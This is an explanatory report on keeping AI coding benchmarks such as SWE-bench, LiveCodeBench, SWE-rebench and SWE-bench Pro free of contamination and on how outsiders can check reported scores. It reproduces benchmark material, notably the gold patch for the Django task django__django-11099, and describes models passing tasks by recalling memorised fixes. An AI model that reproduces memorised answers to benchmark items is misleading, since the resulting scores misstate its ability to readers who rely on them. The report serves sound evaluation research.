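# Keeping AI coding benchmarks uncontaminated and their scores checkable by outsiders

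## What a coding score claims and what it takes to check one

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with an automatic way of marking the answers. Companies that release AI models report the percentage of tasks each model solved, and customers, researchers and governments use these scores to compare models. If the tasks are public, a model's training data may include the answers. This is the most common form of contamination, which means that a model gets information about a task's answer by some means other than the ability being tested. Keeping the tasks secret, however, prevents outsiders from checking the marking.

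SWE-bench set the pattern for this kind of test. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in shared repositories. Users file issues there, which are public tickets that report a bug or request a feature, and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that had been accepted, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. It then ran each candidate's tests before and after the change, and discarded the candidate if the software would not install or if no test went from failing to passing. The remaining 2,294 make up the benchmark.

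### One task from issue to score

The task django__django-11099 is small enough to follow from start to finish. Django is a framework for building websites in Python. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse told its maintainers that two username checkers accept names that end in a line break. Both checkers used the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. They accept these names because `$` in Python also matches just before a final line break. In the same message, Grosse suggested ending the pattern with `\Z` instead, which matches only at the very end of the text.

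The task record that came out of this exchange is in a copy of the benchmark's data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The record holds the issue text and the base commit, an identifier for the exact state of Django's code before the fix. It also holds the gold patch, the original human code change, which is used as the reference solution. Here the gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z` in two lines of one file. Most gold patches are bigger, and the average one in SWE-bench edits 33 lines in a code base of 438,000. The last main part of the record is the test patch, the changes that the same pull request made to Django's tests. Debian's copy of the changed test file, *test_validators.py*, comes from a later Django release. It lists "trailingnewline" followed by a line break among the names that each checker must reject.

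The model receives the issue text and the code at the base commit, but not the tests that will decide whether its code passes. These are called hidden tests, though they are hidden only while the model works, and SWE-bench's are public online. A program called the harness gives the model its task and tools, runs it and collects the answer. Current models work in many steps, opening files, running commands and trying out edits inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The transcript is the full record of what the model wrote, ran and read.

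SWE-bench marks answers automatically. According to its *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the software prepares an environment for the task, applies the model's patch, runs the tests, decides whether the patch resolves the issue and writes a report. The decision depends on two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, check that the bug is gone. Regression tests, which pass both before and after the gold patch, detect when a model fixes one thing by breaking another. The median SWE-bench task has 51 regression tests. The Django task has three fail-to-pass tests. Two cover the username checkers, and the third covers the wording of a password hint, which the gold patch doesn't change. Outsiders can notice this oddity only because the list of tests is public.

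There is no partial credit. If *N* is the number of tasks, and *r* is 1 for a task on which every required test passes and 0 otherwise, then

score = 100 × (sum of all *r*) / *N*.

On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers screened by hand, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points.

The formula leaves out much that affects the score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7 percent with an early harness and 28.3 percent with a better one on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier subset. The number of tasks, *N*, also varies. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the methods page of a research institute that tests models itself, notes that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI uses 484, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. Leaving them out could shift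 a score by at most 3.2 points, and Epoch AI expects a far smaller shift because models had already solved 11 of the 16 in earlier runs. A claim of "70 percent on SWE-bench Verified" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, the harness, the limits on tools and length, and the list of tasks.

### Four parties with different interests

The benchmark owner wrote or holds the tasks and the hidden tests. The developer made the model. The evaluator runs the model on the benchmark. The reader relies on the result, perhaps to choose a coding assistant or to judge how fast AI coding is improving.

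A benchmark's owner wants it to be widely used, wants a reputation for fairness, and wants to stop developers from preparing for the exact questions. The owner therefore has reason to hide the tests and solutions, and would like to know what went into each model's training. A developer would rather not disclose that. Truong, Wang and colleagues observe in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a developer's training data and model parameters are trade secrets, and that a high rank brings customers and investors. The developer would also like to see which tasks its model failed, which is equally useful for improving the model and for coaching it to pass the test. An evaluator wants other people to believe the result, and may have clients to keep. The reader has little to hide and the least access, and wants to know whether the model will do comparable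 work on the reader's own code, which none of the others measures directly.

One organisation often holds several of these roles. OpenAI selected the tasks for SWE-bench Verified with the benchmark's original builders, then ran its own models on them and published the scores. It was both developer and evaluator, and it shared the role of owner. This overlap matters less when the tasks are public, because a reader who doubts the scores can hire someone else to run the test.

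### What an outsider needs, and what secrecy removes

A held-out set is a set of tasks that the owner keeps from the public and from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. Its effect on outside checking varies by item.

| What an outsider needs | What it helps to settle | Under a fully held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | Whether the work is realistic, and whether the model knew it already | Outsiders lose them |
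| The hidden tests and gold patches | Whether a pass means a correct fix | Outsiders lose them |
| The harness and its settings | How much help the model had, and which tasks counted | Can stay public |
| The identity of the model | Whether the model under test is the one that customers get | Secrecy leaves the question open, and outsiders cannot rerun the test on the customers' version |
| The transcripts | Whether the model worked the answer out, remembered it or found it | Outsiders lose most of them, since transcripts quote the tasks |

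Owners can also withhold only part of a benchmark, often by dividing it into splits with different access rules. SWE-bench Multimodal, whose tasks include screenshots, has a development split of 100 tasks and a test split of 500. In the test split, SWE-bench leaves the gold patch and the test patch blank, though outsiders can still read the issues. According to SWE-bench, the only way to grade answers on that split is to submit them to its online service.

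Model identity is the easiest item to take for granted. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* specifies a file to submit for grading, with three fields per task: the task's label, the patch and the model's name, which the submitter types in. Anyone can grade the patch again and confirm that it passes, but another model or a person could have written it, or the submitter could have copied it from the gold patch.

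Transcripts matter because contamination can happen during the test as well as in training. In run-time leakage, the model gets the answer from a source such as the web or later entries in the repository's version history. To prevent this, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the later history. It also publishes its prompt, tool list, length limits and a log viewer, so readers can look for other ways the model could have obtained the answer. An evaluator with secret tasks can take the same precautions but cannot open the logs to everyone.

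### Content and design

Truong and colleagues propose that a benchmark's owner keep its content private, to prevent coaching, and make its design public, to earn trust. They define content as the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method for adding up the results. They define design as the ability the test is supposed to measure, plus the evidence that the scores measure it. Their precedent is the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose questions are confidential but whose specifications and validity studies are published.

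In SWE-bench, the content would be the issues, the code snapshots, the gold patches, the tests, the all-must-pass rule and the percentage. The design would be the claim that fixing such issues reflects skill at software engineering, along with whatever supports that claim. This division is useful but fits coding benchmarks loosely. The harness has no clear place in it, although GPT-4's results show that the choice of harness can multiply a score by ten. Truong and colleagues also classify the scoring rule inconsistently, as content in their definition and as design in their argument for openness. For a coding benchmark, it makes sense to publish the rule and hide the tests, because knowing that every test must pass doesn't reveal any answers.

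A harder problem is that readers partly need to see a benchmark's tasks to judge its design. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, and the review removed 68.3 percent of them for vague issue texts, unfair tests or other faults. Because the tasks are public, a reader who doubts that figure can read a few and judge for themselves. If the tasks were private, the reader would have to take the figure on trust. Truong and colleagues concede that with SEAL, a set of private leaderboards run by the data company Scale AI, outside researchers cannot verify the results, study the errors on particular tasks or confirm that no model had seen the questions.

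Because of the last item on that list, outsiders can't check whether keeping tasks secret has worked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the post in which the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark, describes how its staff tested rival models for memorised tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the label django__django-11099, wrote out the two corrected lines and their position in the file. OpenAI could recognise this as recall because it could compare the output with the gold patch. Only people who have the secret tasks can run such a test on a held-out set.

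Keeping tasks secret sacrifices some openness to prevent false scores that come from training on the tasks or their solutions, and it works only as long as the tasks stay secret. It does not prevent an evaluator from dropping hard tasks, reporting the best of several runs, testing a specially prepared model or marking with bad tests, and it deprives outsiders of the material they would need to catch any of these. Ordinary use can also expose the tasks. Truong and colleagues point out that when a model runs on its developer's servers, every question has to be sent there, and the developer can log it. In a coding benchmark, the evaluator can limit the exposure by keeping the hidden tests and the gold patch on its own machine, but a developer with the questions can still pay programmers to write the answers.

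### Three different checks

People who ask whether a score has been "verified" may mean any of three things, and confirming one is weak evidence for the others.

Repeating the run means giving the same model the same tasks in the same harness and comparing the results. Harbor, a framework for running such benchmarks, did this with GPT-5 mini on 499 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The official score was 56.3 percent, and three new runs averaged 54.5, with a margin of 0.7. A gap of that size is unsurprising, since a model's answers vary between runs and the computing environment differs. However, Epoch AI quotes 59.9 percent for the same model from the official leaderboard. A change of harness may be the reason, since SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1.x and 2.x of its standard harness are not necessarily comparable. Repeating a run requires the tasks, tests, settings and continued access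 to the model, which its developer can withdraw at any time.

A new run that lands near a reported score makes that score plausible, but it cannot confirm that the original run took place as reported, with the evaluator running that model once on the whole task list. The usual evidence for that is files from the submitter. SWE-bench requires leaderboard entrants to hand in their patches, logs and reasoning traces, according to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, a summary of the project's public archive. Such files make a result more laborious to fabricate, and a careful reader may find inconsistencies in them, but the submitter creates them all. They can also contain honest mistakes. If an evaluator reuses a run's label with a different patch, SWE-bench's harness returns the stored result of the earlier patch without running the new one. Stronger evidence would have to come from something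 the submitter cannot edit. Two candidates are an attestation, which is a statement signed by secure hardware recording which program ran, on which inputs and with what output, and a commitment, which is a cryptographic value that fixes data without revealing it, so that later changes can be detected. Neither requires the benchmark's owner to publish the tasks.

Evidence about a run cannot confirm that the test measures what its owner claims, because that depends on the tasks. Suppose a model remembers the Django fix, types `\Z` in the right two places and passes. The run is genuine, and anyone can repeat it with the same outcome, but it is almost no evidence that the model can find a bug it has never seen. Memorization is only one possible fault. Jimenez and colleagues themselves cautioned that passing tests does not make code reliable, since models' patches are often less thorough, less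 efficient or harder to read than human ones. Judging whether the test measures what its owner claims takes people who can read the tasks and the tests, as well as results from outside the benchmark to compare with the score. When the test set is held out, the owner decides who can read it.

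## Choosing tasks that models have not seen

Even if an owner keeps a new test set private, models may already have been trained on the answers, because the code behind the tasks was public before the owner chose it. Where the tasks come from therefore matters as much as who can read them. Owners have tried recent problems, code under restrictive licences, code bought from companies, and tasks that people or programs write from scratch. Each source blocks some of the ways answers can get into training data, but has its own drawbacks.

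### Four routes into training

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the remedy it defeats. It distinguishes four routes by what the training data reveals, and treats run-time leakage separately.

**The item** itself may be in the training data, in any form. For example, the public copy of SWE-bench's data shows the Django issue next to its gold patch. Reworded and translated copies count too, and filters that look for matching runs of words miss them. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level after training on rephrased test questions.

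A model may have trained on the source material for a task even if the task itself never leaked. If an owner had written the Django task yesterday and shown it to nobody, a model trained on Django's repository would still have seen the two-line fix, which has been there for years.

A task can become contaminated after it is written if someone later publishes an answer that did not exist at the time. For example, a benchmark owner might base a private task on an open bug report that nobody has solved. If the maintainers find the cause months later and explain it in their release notes, the next model could train on that explanation.

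A task can be new even though the model has seen many like it. Many programs check text with a regular expression that ends in `$`, and a model that has read enough corrections replacing `$` with `\Z` may make the same change in an unfamiliar program without working out why. Whether this counts as contamination depends on what the benchmark's owner claims to measure. Spotting a common bug is a programming skill, but it is poor evidence of the ability to diagnose an unusual one. Angulo and colleagues suggest that, before scoring, the evaluator choose changes that leave the required skill the same, such as new names or numbers, and then report scores on both the original and the altered tasks. A gap larger than chance is evidence that the model relied on having seen similar tasks.

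Angulo and colleagues claim that holding out a test set closes only the item route. For the source route, this is true by definition, because they distinguish the two routes by whether holding out the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. The claim matters in practice because so many coding tasks have public sources. One example is SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's benchmark of longer tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 858 tasks that they keep private but took from open-source projects. Any model may therefore have read the fixes, even though none should have read the task descriptions.

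If the owner of a coding benchmark keeps the source repository private as well as the tasks, both are protected, although most of that protection comes from the choice of repository. Keeping the tasks secret also makes it harder for a developer to produce thousands of similar ones, but this protection is weak when the owner's method for creating tasks is public and anyone can run it.

Angulo and colleagues identified the four routes by logical division, and acknowledge that they have not yet tested this division against documented cases on a broad set of benchmarks. A model's behaviour often does not show which route an answer took. For example, Gemini 3 Flash could have learned the Django fix it recited from SWE-bench's data or from Django's history.

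### Problems newer than the model

The simplest way to find unseen tasks is to wait for new ones. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) collects 612 problems from programming contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and August 2024, and records each contest's date. It scores a model only on problems published after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. If the developer has not disclosed a cutoff, it uses the model's release date. If the dates are correct, this rules out contamination by the item, source and later-event routes, because neither the problem nor any discussion of it existed when the training data ended.

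The dates also help to detect contamination. A 33-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60 percent of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. Codestral, a model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5 percent on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3 percent on later ones. Several models' scores fell at different times, each near the model's own training cutoff or release, and harder contests would not produce that pattern. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level, so the contamination seems to have been specific to LeetCode. However, individual scores are noisy because each two-month window has only about 40 LeetCode problems.

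Outsiders usually have to trust the developer's word on a model's training cutoff. Further training after the main run can also move the cutoff without the developer announcing it. Angulo and colleagues call a split by date "evidence, not proof", and cite research in which reformatting the questions alone created or removed a drop in scores at the cutoff.

The supply of clean problems also shrinks as models get newer. None of the 612 problems would be clean for a model whose training data ran past August 2024, so the benchmark's owner has to keep collecting new ones. Contest problems are short, self-contained puzzles, and Jain and colleagues concede that success on them may not reflect how people use these models.

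### Live benchmarks from repositories

Repository tasks are closer to real work but take more work to prepare, because someone has to install each project as it stood on a given day and make its tests run. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* that 68 expert annotators took about a year to produce the 1,632 tasks in Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark covering several programming languages. At that rate, an owner could not replace a benchmark every month.

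Live repository benchmarks use AI for most of this work. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), built at the cloud company Nebius, started with about 450,000 pull requests and kept about 153,400 after filtering for licence, size and the presence of tests. A language model read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, and a script then ran the tests before and after the human fix, much as SWE-bench does. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. The process found working instructions for at least one task in only 31 percent of repositories, so the collection probably favours projects that are easy to install.

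Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft built SWE-bench-Live in a similar way. An AI agent sets up each project, and a modified package index hides any software library released after the task's date, since newer libraries often break old code. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, all based on issues opened since January 2024.

Both teams found that models did worse on the newer tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues compared scores on SWE-bench Verified with scores on tasks from March and April 2025:

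| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

Contamination would explain the gap, but so would harder or lower-quality tasks. DeepSeek's model lost 46 percent of its score and Qwen's only 18 percent. Such unequal losses would be expected if some models had seen more of SWE-bench than others, but hard tasks also lower some models' scores more than others'. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that their automatic collection lets in some vague or unsolvable tasks, which lowers every score.

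One way to look for tasks with unfair tests or unclear issues is to train a model to imitate the human reviewers of SWE-bench Verified. On 413 test cases, one such model matched the humans 67 percent of the time on whether the tests were fair and 79 percent of the time on whether the issue was clear. Always giving the more common answer about clarity would have scored 80 percent.

### How fresh the live benchmarks are

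In the February 2026 round of its leaderboard, SWE-rebench (2026) tested models on 57 tasks from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3 percent, and the next four entries scored between 62.8 and 64.4. A single task is worth 1.75 points. The margin of error printed beside the top score, 0.66 points, covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. The luck of which tasks turned up that month adds a standard error of about

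√(0.653 × 0.347 / 57) ≈ 0.063,

or 6.3 percentage points. Models that take the same tasks share much of this luck, so the differences between them are more reliable than the scores themselves. Even so, 57 tasks are too few to rank models that are one point apart.

SWE-rebench marks a result in red when any task is older than the model's release. The release date is a cautious choice, since training data normally ends well before it. But developers release models so often that the rule soon applies to recent ones. The GPT-5.4 version on the February list is dated 5 March 2026, so by the site's rule its result may be contaminated. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026), the project has since moved from monthly rounds to larger batches, with 110 new tasks for March to May. Larger batches reduce noise, but they also give developers more time to release models newer than some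 of the tasks.

Tasks from old rounds do not stay clean, because developers can train on them once they are published. In June, Andriushchenko (2026) announced in *SWE-rebench leaderboard* that the project had published 860 of its Python tasks with ready-made environments, which let outsiders repeat the tests. The 21,336 tasks in the original collection were meant for training from the start, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the method beyond Python. A developer can therefore train a model on thousands of tasks made in the same way as next month's test. Testing only on newer tasks does not prevent the model from learning patterns they share with the older ones.

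SWE-bench-Live (2025) shows how much this approach depends on upkeep. Its makers planned monthly updates, but in March 2026 the latest dataset news on its homepage was from June 2025, when the collection had grown to 1,565 tasks drawn from 164 repositories. The project was still active, with updates to separate sets for other languages and for Windows in early 2026. Even when a benchmark is called "live", readers still have to check the dates of the tasks behind a score.

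Constantly changing a benchmark also makes progress harder to measure. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues object in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) that a changing set of tasks gives no stable baseline. SWE-rebench changes its method as well as its tasks. In February 2026 it removed worked examples from the prompt, dropped an 80-step limit and began supplying function names for some tasks. If a model scored higher in February than in January, any of these changes may be the reason.

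### Copyleft code

Some benchmark owners look for code that model developers would rather avoid. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), let anyone copy and change a program, but whoever distributes a changed version must share its code on the same terms. A company with a closed model may worry about how that condition affects its product. Deng and colleagues therefore chose copyleft projects for the open part of SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 tasks from 11 repositories. They argue that the licences create "legal barriers" to commercial training and make it unlikely that proprietary models have seen the code.

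A licence such as the GPL deters only developers who worry about its terms. It does not stop a web crawler from downloading the files. A developer may decide that the terms do not cover training, or may never check them, and outsiders have no way of knowing. People also copy code without its licence notice. If a student pastes a GPL file into a coursework repository this way, a developer who filters by licence will keep the copy.

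*AgentSeal*, an audit posted on Hugging Face's forum, searched public code for such copies of material from all 731 open tasks. It found the gold patch's text outside the original project for 234 of them, or 32 percent. For 12 tasks, it found exact overlaps with an index of code that stands in for a training set. It also reported that the hidden tests for 148 tasks were visible in the original pull requests. The true number may well be higher, because Deng and colleagues take their tests from the projects' own commits.

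These findings weaken the case for relying on copyleft, but they do not show that any model trained on the copies. The audit did not run any models. It also had no dates for the 234 matches, so some of the copies may be newer than the models people want to test. Others may be mirrors of the original project or copies made by people running SWE-bench Pro. AgentSeal acknowledges these limits and declines to call 32 percent a contamination rate.

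They report that 76 source repositories are probably in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, but the 731 tasks come from only 11 repositories. The check uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that can wrongly report a match, though false matches would not explain a count above 11. The figure can't be used as evidence without an explanation of what the 76 refers to. The 12 exact overlaps are more informative, and they amount to less than 2 percent of the tasks.

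### Private company code

Code that was never public offers stronger protection. For another part of SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues bought 18 repositories from startups and made 276 tasks from them. While the code stays private, models cannot get the tasks, their source code or the eventual fixes from public data.

Models did far worse on the private tasks. GPT-5 solved 41.8 percent of the open copyleft tasks but 15.7 percent of the private ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.7 to 9.1 percent. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code, but contamination of the open tasks or differences in how the two sets were built could also explain part of it. Outsiders cannot tell which of these caused the gap, because legal restrictions prevent Scale AI from releasing the private code.

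Models may also have seen private code. A startup's engineers may have used AI assistants that sent the code to an AI developer's servers, and running the benchmark sends it there again. Unless the contract forbids it, the startup can later publish the code or sell it as training data. Most company software also relies on public libraries and standard designs, so a model can still use patterns it learned from similar public code.

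Readers also have to trust the owner's choice of code. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology company's open benchmark, raises this objection to CursorBench, which a coding-tool vendor builds from real sessions with its product. Outsiders cannot inspect that selection or rule out a bias towards the vendor's own agent. Scale AI doesn't sell a rival coding model, but readers of its private results also have difficulty judging whether code from 18 startups represents company software in general.

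### Tasks written from scratch

Experts can write tasks that have no public original. This removes most of the risk that a model saw a task's source in training, but some remains because people who write problems borrow from ones they remember. Angulo and colleagues recommend tasks whose answer does not appear in any single source, so that a solver has to combine several.

Jain and colleagues concluded that some models were overfitted to HumanEval, an early benchmark of 164 handwritten programming problems. They compared scores on a version of HumanEval with stricter tests to scores on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, which come from programming contests. One small DeepSeek model scored 60 percent on the HumanEval problems, outranking a model about 100 times its size, but 26 percent on the LiveCodeBench ones. Most of the models with such a gap were openly available and had received extra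 training, while base models and closed commercial models performed about equally on both sets. The models with the gap may have trained on the published HumanEval problems or on many similar exercises, and the comparison cannot show which.

Handwritten tasks need to be kept secret from the start, and they are expensive to produce. The 68 annotators of Multi-SWE-bench averaged 24 tasks each in about a year, and they started from existing fixes. Writing the program, request, solution and tests from scratch would presumably take longer. An owner who spends that much on each task will want to reuse it for years, and each use increases the risk of a leak.

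### Rewritten and generated tasks

Rewriting the description is an easier way to disguise an existing task. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, published in July 2026, has 80 coding tasks, of which 34 come from real commits in open-source projects. For these 34, the team replaced the original issue text with a short, casual request in the voice of a colleague, such as a product manager or a tester. The request leaves out the cause of the problem and often the file to change. A web search for its wording will not find the original discussion.

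This approach disguises the question more than the answer. For example, the Django task could be presented as a complaint from a support worker that two customers seem to have the same username and one of them cannot log in. A model that opens the relevant file would still see the old pattern ending in `$`, and it might remember that later versions of Django have `\Z` there. The report notes that a model may already have seen the original commit. The team also publishes the tests and reference solutions, so models can be trained on the tasks themselves from the day of release.

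The other 46 tasks contain no original code for a model to remember. The team invented the whole project for 22 of them. The remaining 24 are clean-room versions, which reproduce what an existing program does without copying its code. Four of these are Python versions of programs written in other languages. Clean-room versions keep the original program's design, so a model that knows that program will have an advantage.

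Owners can also generate tasks from templates, for example by inserting a known kind of bug at a random place in working code. Angulo and colleagues favour publishing the generator instead of a fixed list of tasks. Outsiders can then study the kind of task in detail and produce new examples, while the tasks for the next test have not yet been generated. This is one of the more promising options for an owner who wants both secrecy and outside checking.

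But developers can also use a public generator to make training data. SWE-smith already contains 50,000 synthetic tasks, made partly automatically from 128 repositories, and a model trained on enough output from one generator may learn the patterns its tasks share. Angulo and colleagues list publishing the generator as a remedy for this kind of contamination, which seems optimistic unless the owner also varies the templates. Zhang and colleagues doubt that synthetic tasks capture the complexity of human code and human mistakes, and Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that rephrasing tends to make a benchmark less useful and change its difficulty.

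### Canary strings, passwords and new versions

Owners who publish their tasks can still try to keep them out of training data by placing a canary string, which is a long random code, in every file of the benchmark. Developers can then search their data for the string and delete any file that contains it. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the benchmark. Filtering depends on the developer's cooperation, and it misses files if someone who copies them carelessly removes the string. The string also marks only the benchmark's own files. For a coding task, the original repository contains the same fix without the string, so a developer who deletes every marked file can still train on the answer.

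Password-protecting a benchmark's files prevents accidental contamination by crawlers, which cannot read the encrypted copies they collect. But the owner usually posts the password nearby for researchers, so any developer who wants the tasks can open them. The protection also ends when one user uploads a readable copy. Angulo and colleagues therefore pair encryption with a licence that forbids redistribution, but the licence works only if people obey it. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that new benchmarks spread quickly into forums and other datasets, and that even benchmarks with controlled access can reach training data indirectly.

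Benchmark owners can release new versions periodically, on the assumption that models will eventually be exposed to the existing tasks. The Tencent team plans to do this, and offers canary strings as an optional extra. Each version is uncontaminated at first but risks exposure once it is public, so the protection depends on how often the owner can produce a new one. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable unless someone runs the same models on both.

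Al-Lawati and colleagues want a way to publish test questions that would not depend on anyone's goodwill. They propose withholding the text and publishing the internal numerical state that a model builds when it reads a question. The model could answer from that state, but standard training needs the text. Because the state is specific to one model, other models would need it translated, and the proposal draws on research into similarities between models to do this.

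The idea doesn't suit coding benchmarks well. A coding agent needs readable code because it has to open files and run programs over many steps. A developer might also recover the text by loading the state and asking the model to repeat the question. And because people couldn't read the benchmark, outsiders would be no better able to judge its tasks than if it were secret.

### Sources and routes compared

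In the table, "closed" means that the route gives a model no help as long as the stated condition holds.

| Source of tasks | The item | The source | The later event | The pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated contest problems | Closed if the training data ends before the contest | Closed on the same condition | Closed on the same condition | Open |
| Live repository tasks | Closed if the training data ends before the issue and its fix | Closed for the fix, open for the older code around it | Closed on the same condition as the item | Open, with thousands of similar tasks available for training |
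| Public copyleft code | Open once the tasks are public, apart from the legal deterrent | Open, apart from the legal deterrent | Open, apart from the legal deterrent | Open |
| Private company code | Closed until a leak or a logged test run | Closed while the code stays private | Closed while the fix stays private | Open where the code follows common designs |
| Tasks written by experts | Closed while the tasks stay secret | Mostly closed, unless the writer borrowed | Closed unless someone publishes a solution to the same problem | Open |
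| Public commits with rewritten requests | Open once the tasks are public | Open, though the original wording no longer points to the fix | Open | Partly closed, since the request looks unfamiliar |
| Tasks generated from templates | Closed for examples made after training | Depends on the code that the generator alters | Closed if the generator creates both problem and answer | Open if developers can train on the generator's output |

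## Holding tasks back and testing for memorisation

A benchmark owner who publishes some tasks and hides the rest can compare every model's scores on the two groups. A model that does much better on the published tasks may have memorised them. SWE-bench Pro allows this comparison, but its results are easy to misread, and outsiders cannot see the most useful ones.

### Who may see each split

Deng and colleagues divide the 1,865 tasks of SWE-bench Pro into three splits, each with its own rule of access.

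| Split | Tasks | Where the code comes from | Who can see the tasks | Who can see the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories with copyleft licences | Anyone | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other repositories of the same kind | Scale AI | Scale AI |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 repositories bought from startups | Scale AI | Anyone |

Scale AI keeps the held-out split to check later whether models are overfitted to the public tasks, meaning that they do better on those tasks than on similar ones. The commercial split tests models on company code. To avoid leaking commercial tasks, Deng and colleagues used only public ones to study how models fail, so outsiders cannot tell whether models fail on company code for the same reasons as on open-source code.

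Scale AI does not appear to have published any held-out scores. There are none in the paper or in the summary that Deng and colleagues wrote for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and they state on their leaderboard page that held-out results will not go on the public leaderboards. Only Scale AI can therefore make the comparison the split was built for, and outsiders do not know whether it has. Publishing one overall score per model would reveal very little about the 858 tasks.

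### Scores on the public and commercial splits

In the paper's main results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads the public split with 43.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1 leads the commercial split with 17.8 percent.

GPT-5's drop at high reasoning effort, from 41.8 percent to 15.7, compares runs with different limits. According to the leaderboard page, the public score comes from runs with no cost limit and up to 250 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model writes something or uses a tool. The commercial score apparently comes from an earlier series, which stopped each attempt at 50 turns or two dollars. Scale AI began the longer runs because these caps held the models back. The paper also gives public scores under the caps, which are fairer to compare with the commercial scores. The last column below shows the 95 percent margin on the gap, assuming each task is an independent trial.

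| Model | Public, longer runs | Public, capped | Commercial | Gap under the caps | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 points | ±5.3 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | – | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 points | ±5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points | ±5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 points | ±4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | – | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 points | ±4.3 |
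| GPT-4o | – | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 points | ±2.7 |

When the limits match, the gap for GPT-5 at high effort falls from 26.1 points to 10.2, and the gap for Claude Sonnet 4 falls from 33.6 to 8.5. Every model still does worse on company code, but in three of the six rows the gap is within the margin of error.

Training on the benchmark's own task descriptions cannot explain these gaps, because Deng and colleagues tested the models available on 18 September 2025, which were finished before the descriptions came out. The models may still have been trained on the public repositories and the original fixes.

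Newer models also score lower on the commercial split than on the public one. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5 percent on the public split and GPT-5.4 scored 59.1 percent. On the commercial split they scored 51.5 and 43.4 percent, according to a copy of Scale AI's commercial leaderboard that the software company Morph made in September 2026. Unlike the 2025 models, these two were released after the public tasks, so their developers could have trained them on those tasks.

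### What a gap between splits can show

The margin on a gap depends on the size of both splits. If a model's true pass rate is *p* on both, and the splits have *n*₁ and *n*₂ tasks, then

95% margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₁ + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₂ ).

At a pass rate of 50 percent, this gives a gap of about 4.9 points between the public and held-out splits and 6.9 between the public and commercial ones. Smaller gaps could easily be chance. A developer who had trained a model on a few dozen public tasks might therefore escape notice, because turning 30 failures into passes raises the public score by only 4.1 points.

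The formula treats each task as an independent draw, but tasks from one repository share its code, tools and style. Deng and colleagues found some repositories where every model solved less than 10 percent of the tasks, and others where some models solved more than 50 percent. The public split has only 11 repositories, so one or two easy ones can noticeably raise its average.

Suppose the true pass rates of individual repositories typically differ from the average by 11 points, which is modest given that range. If each repository in a split contributes about the same number of tasks, the margin for the public and held-out splits grows from 4.9 to about 10 points, and the margin for the public and commercial splits grows from 6.9 to about 11. Muse Spark's gap of 10 points would then no longer clearly exceed the margin. Adding more tasks from the same repositories would barely reduce these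 margins, because most of the uncertainty now comes from which repositories the owner chose.

The margins of error on Scale AI's leaderboards don't account for variation between repositories. Deng and colleagues calculate them from the binomial distribution, which assumes that tasks are independent, even when they come from the same repository. Differences between repositories partly cancel when a reader compares two models on the same split, but not when the reader compares scores from different splits, because each split uses different repositories.

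Even with a very large number of repositories, the splits could differ in difficulty. Company code may have poorer documentation or longer files than public code. Claude Sonnet 4 often failed on public tasks because it ran out of space in its context window, so longer files would hurt it more than most models.

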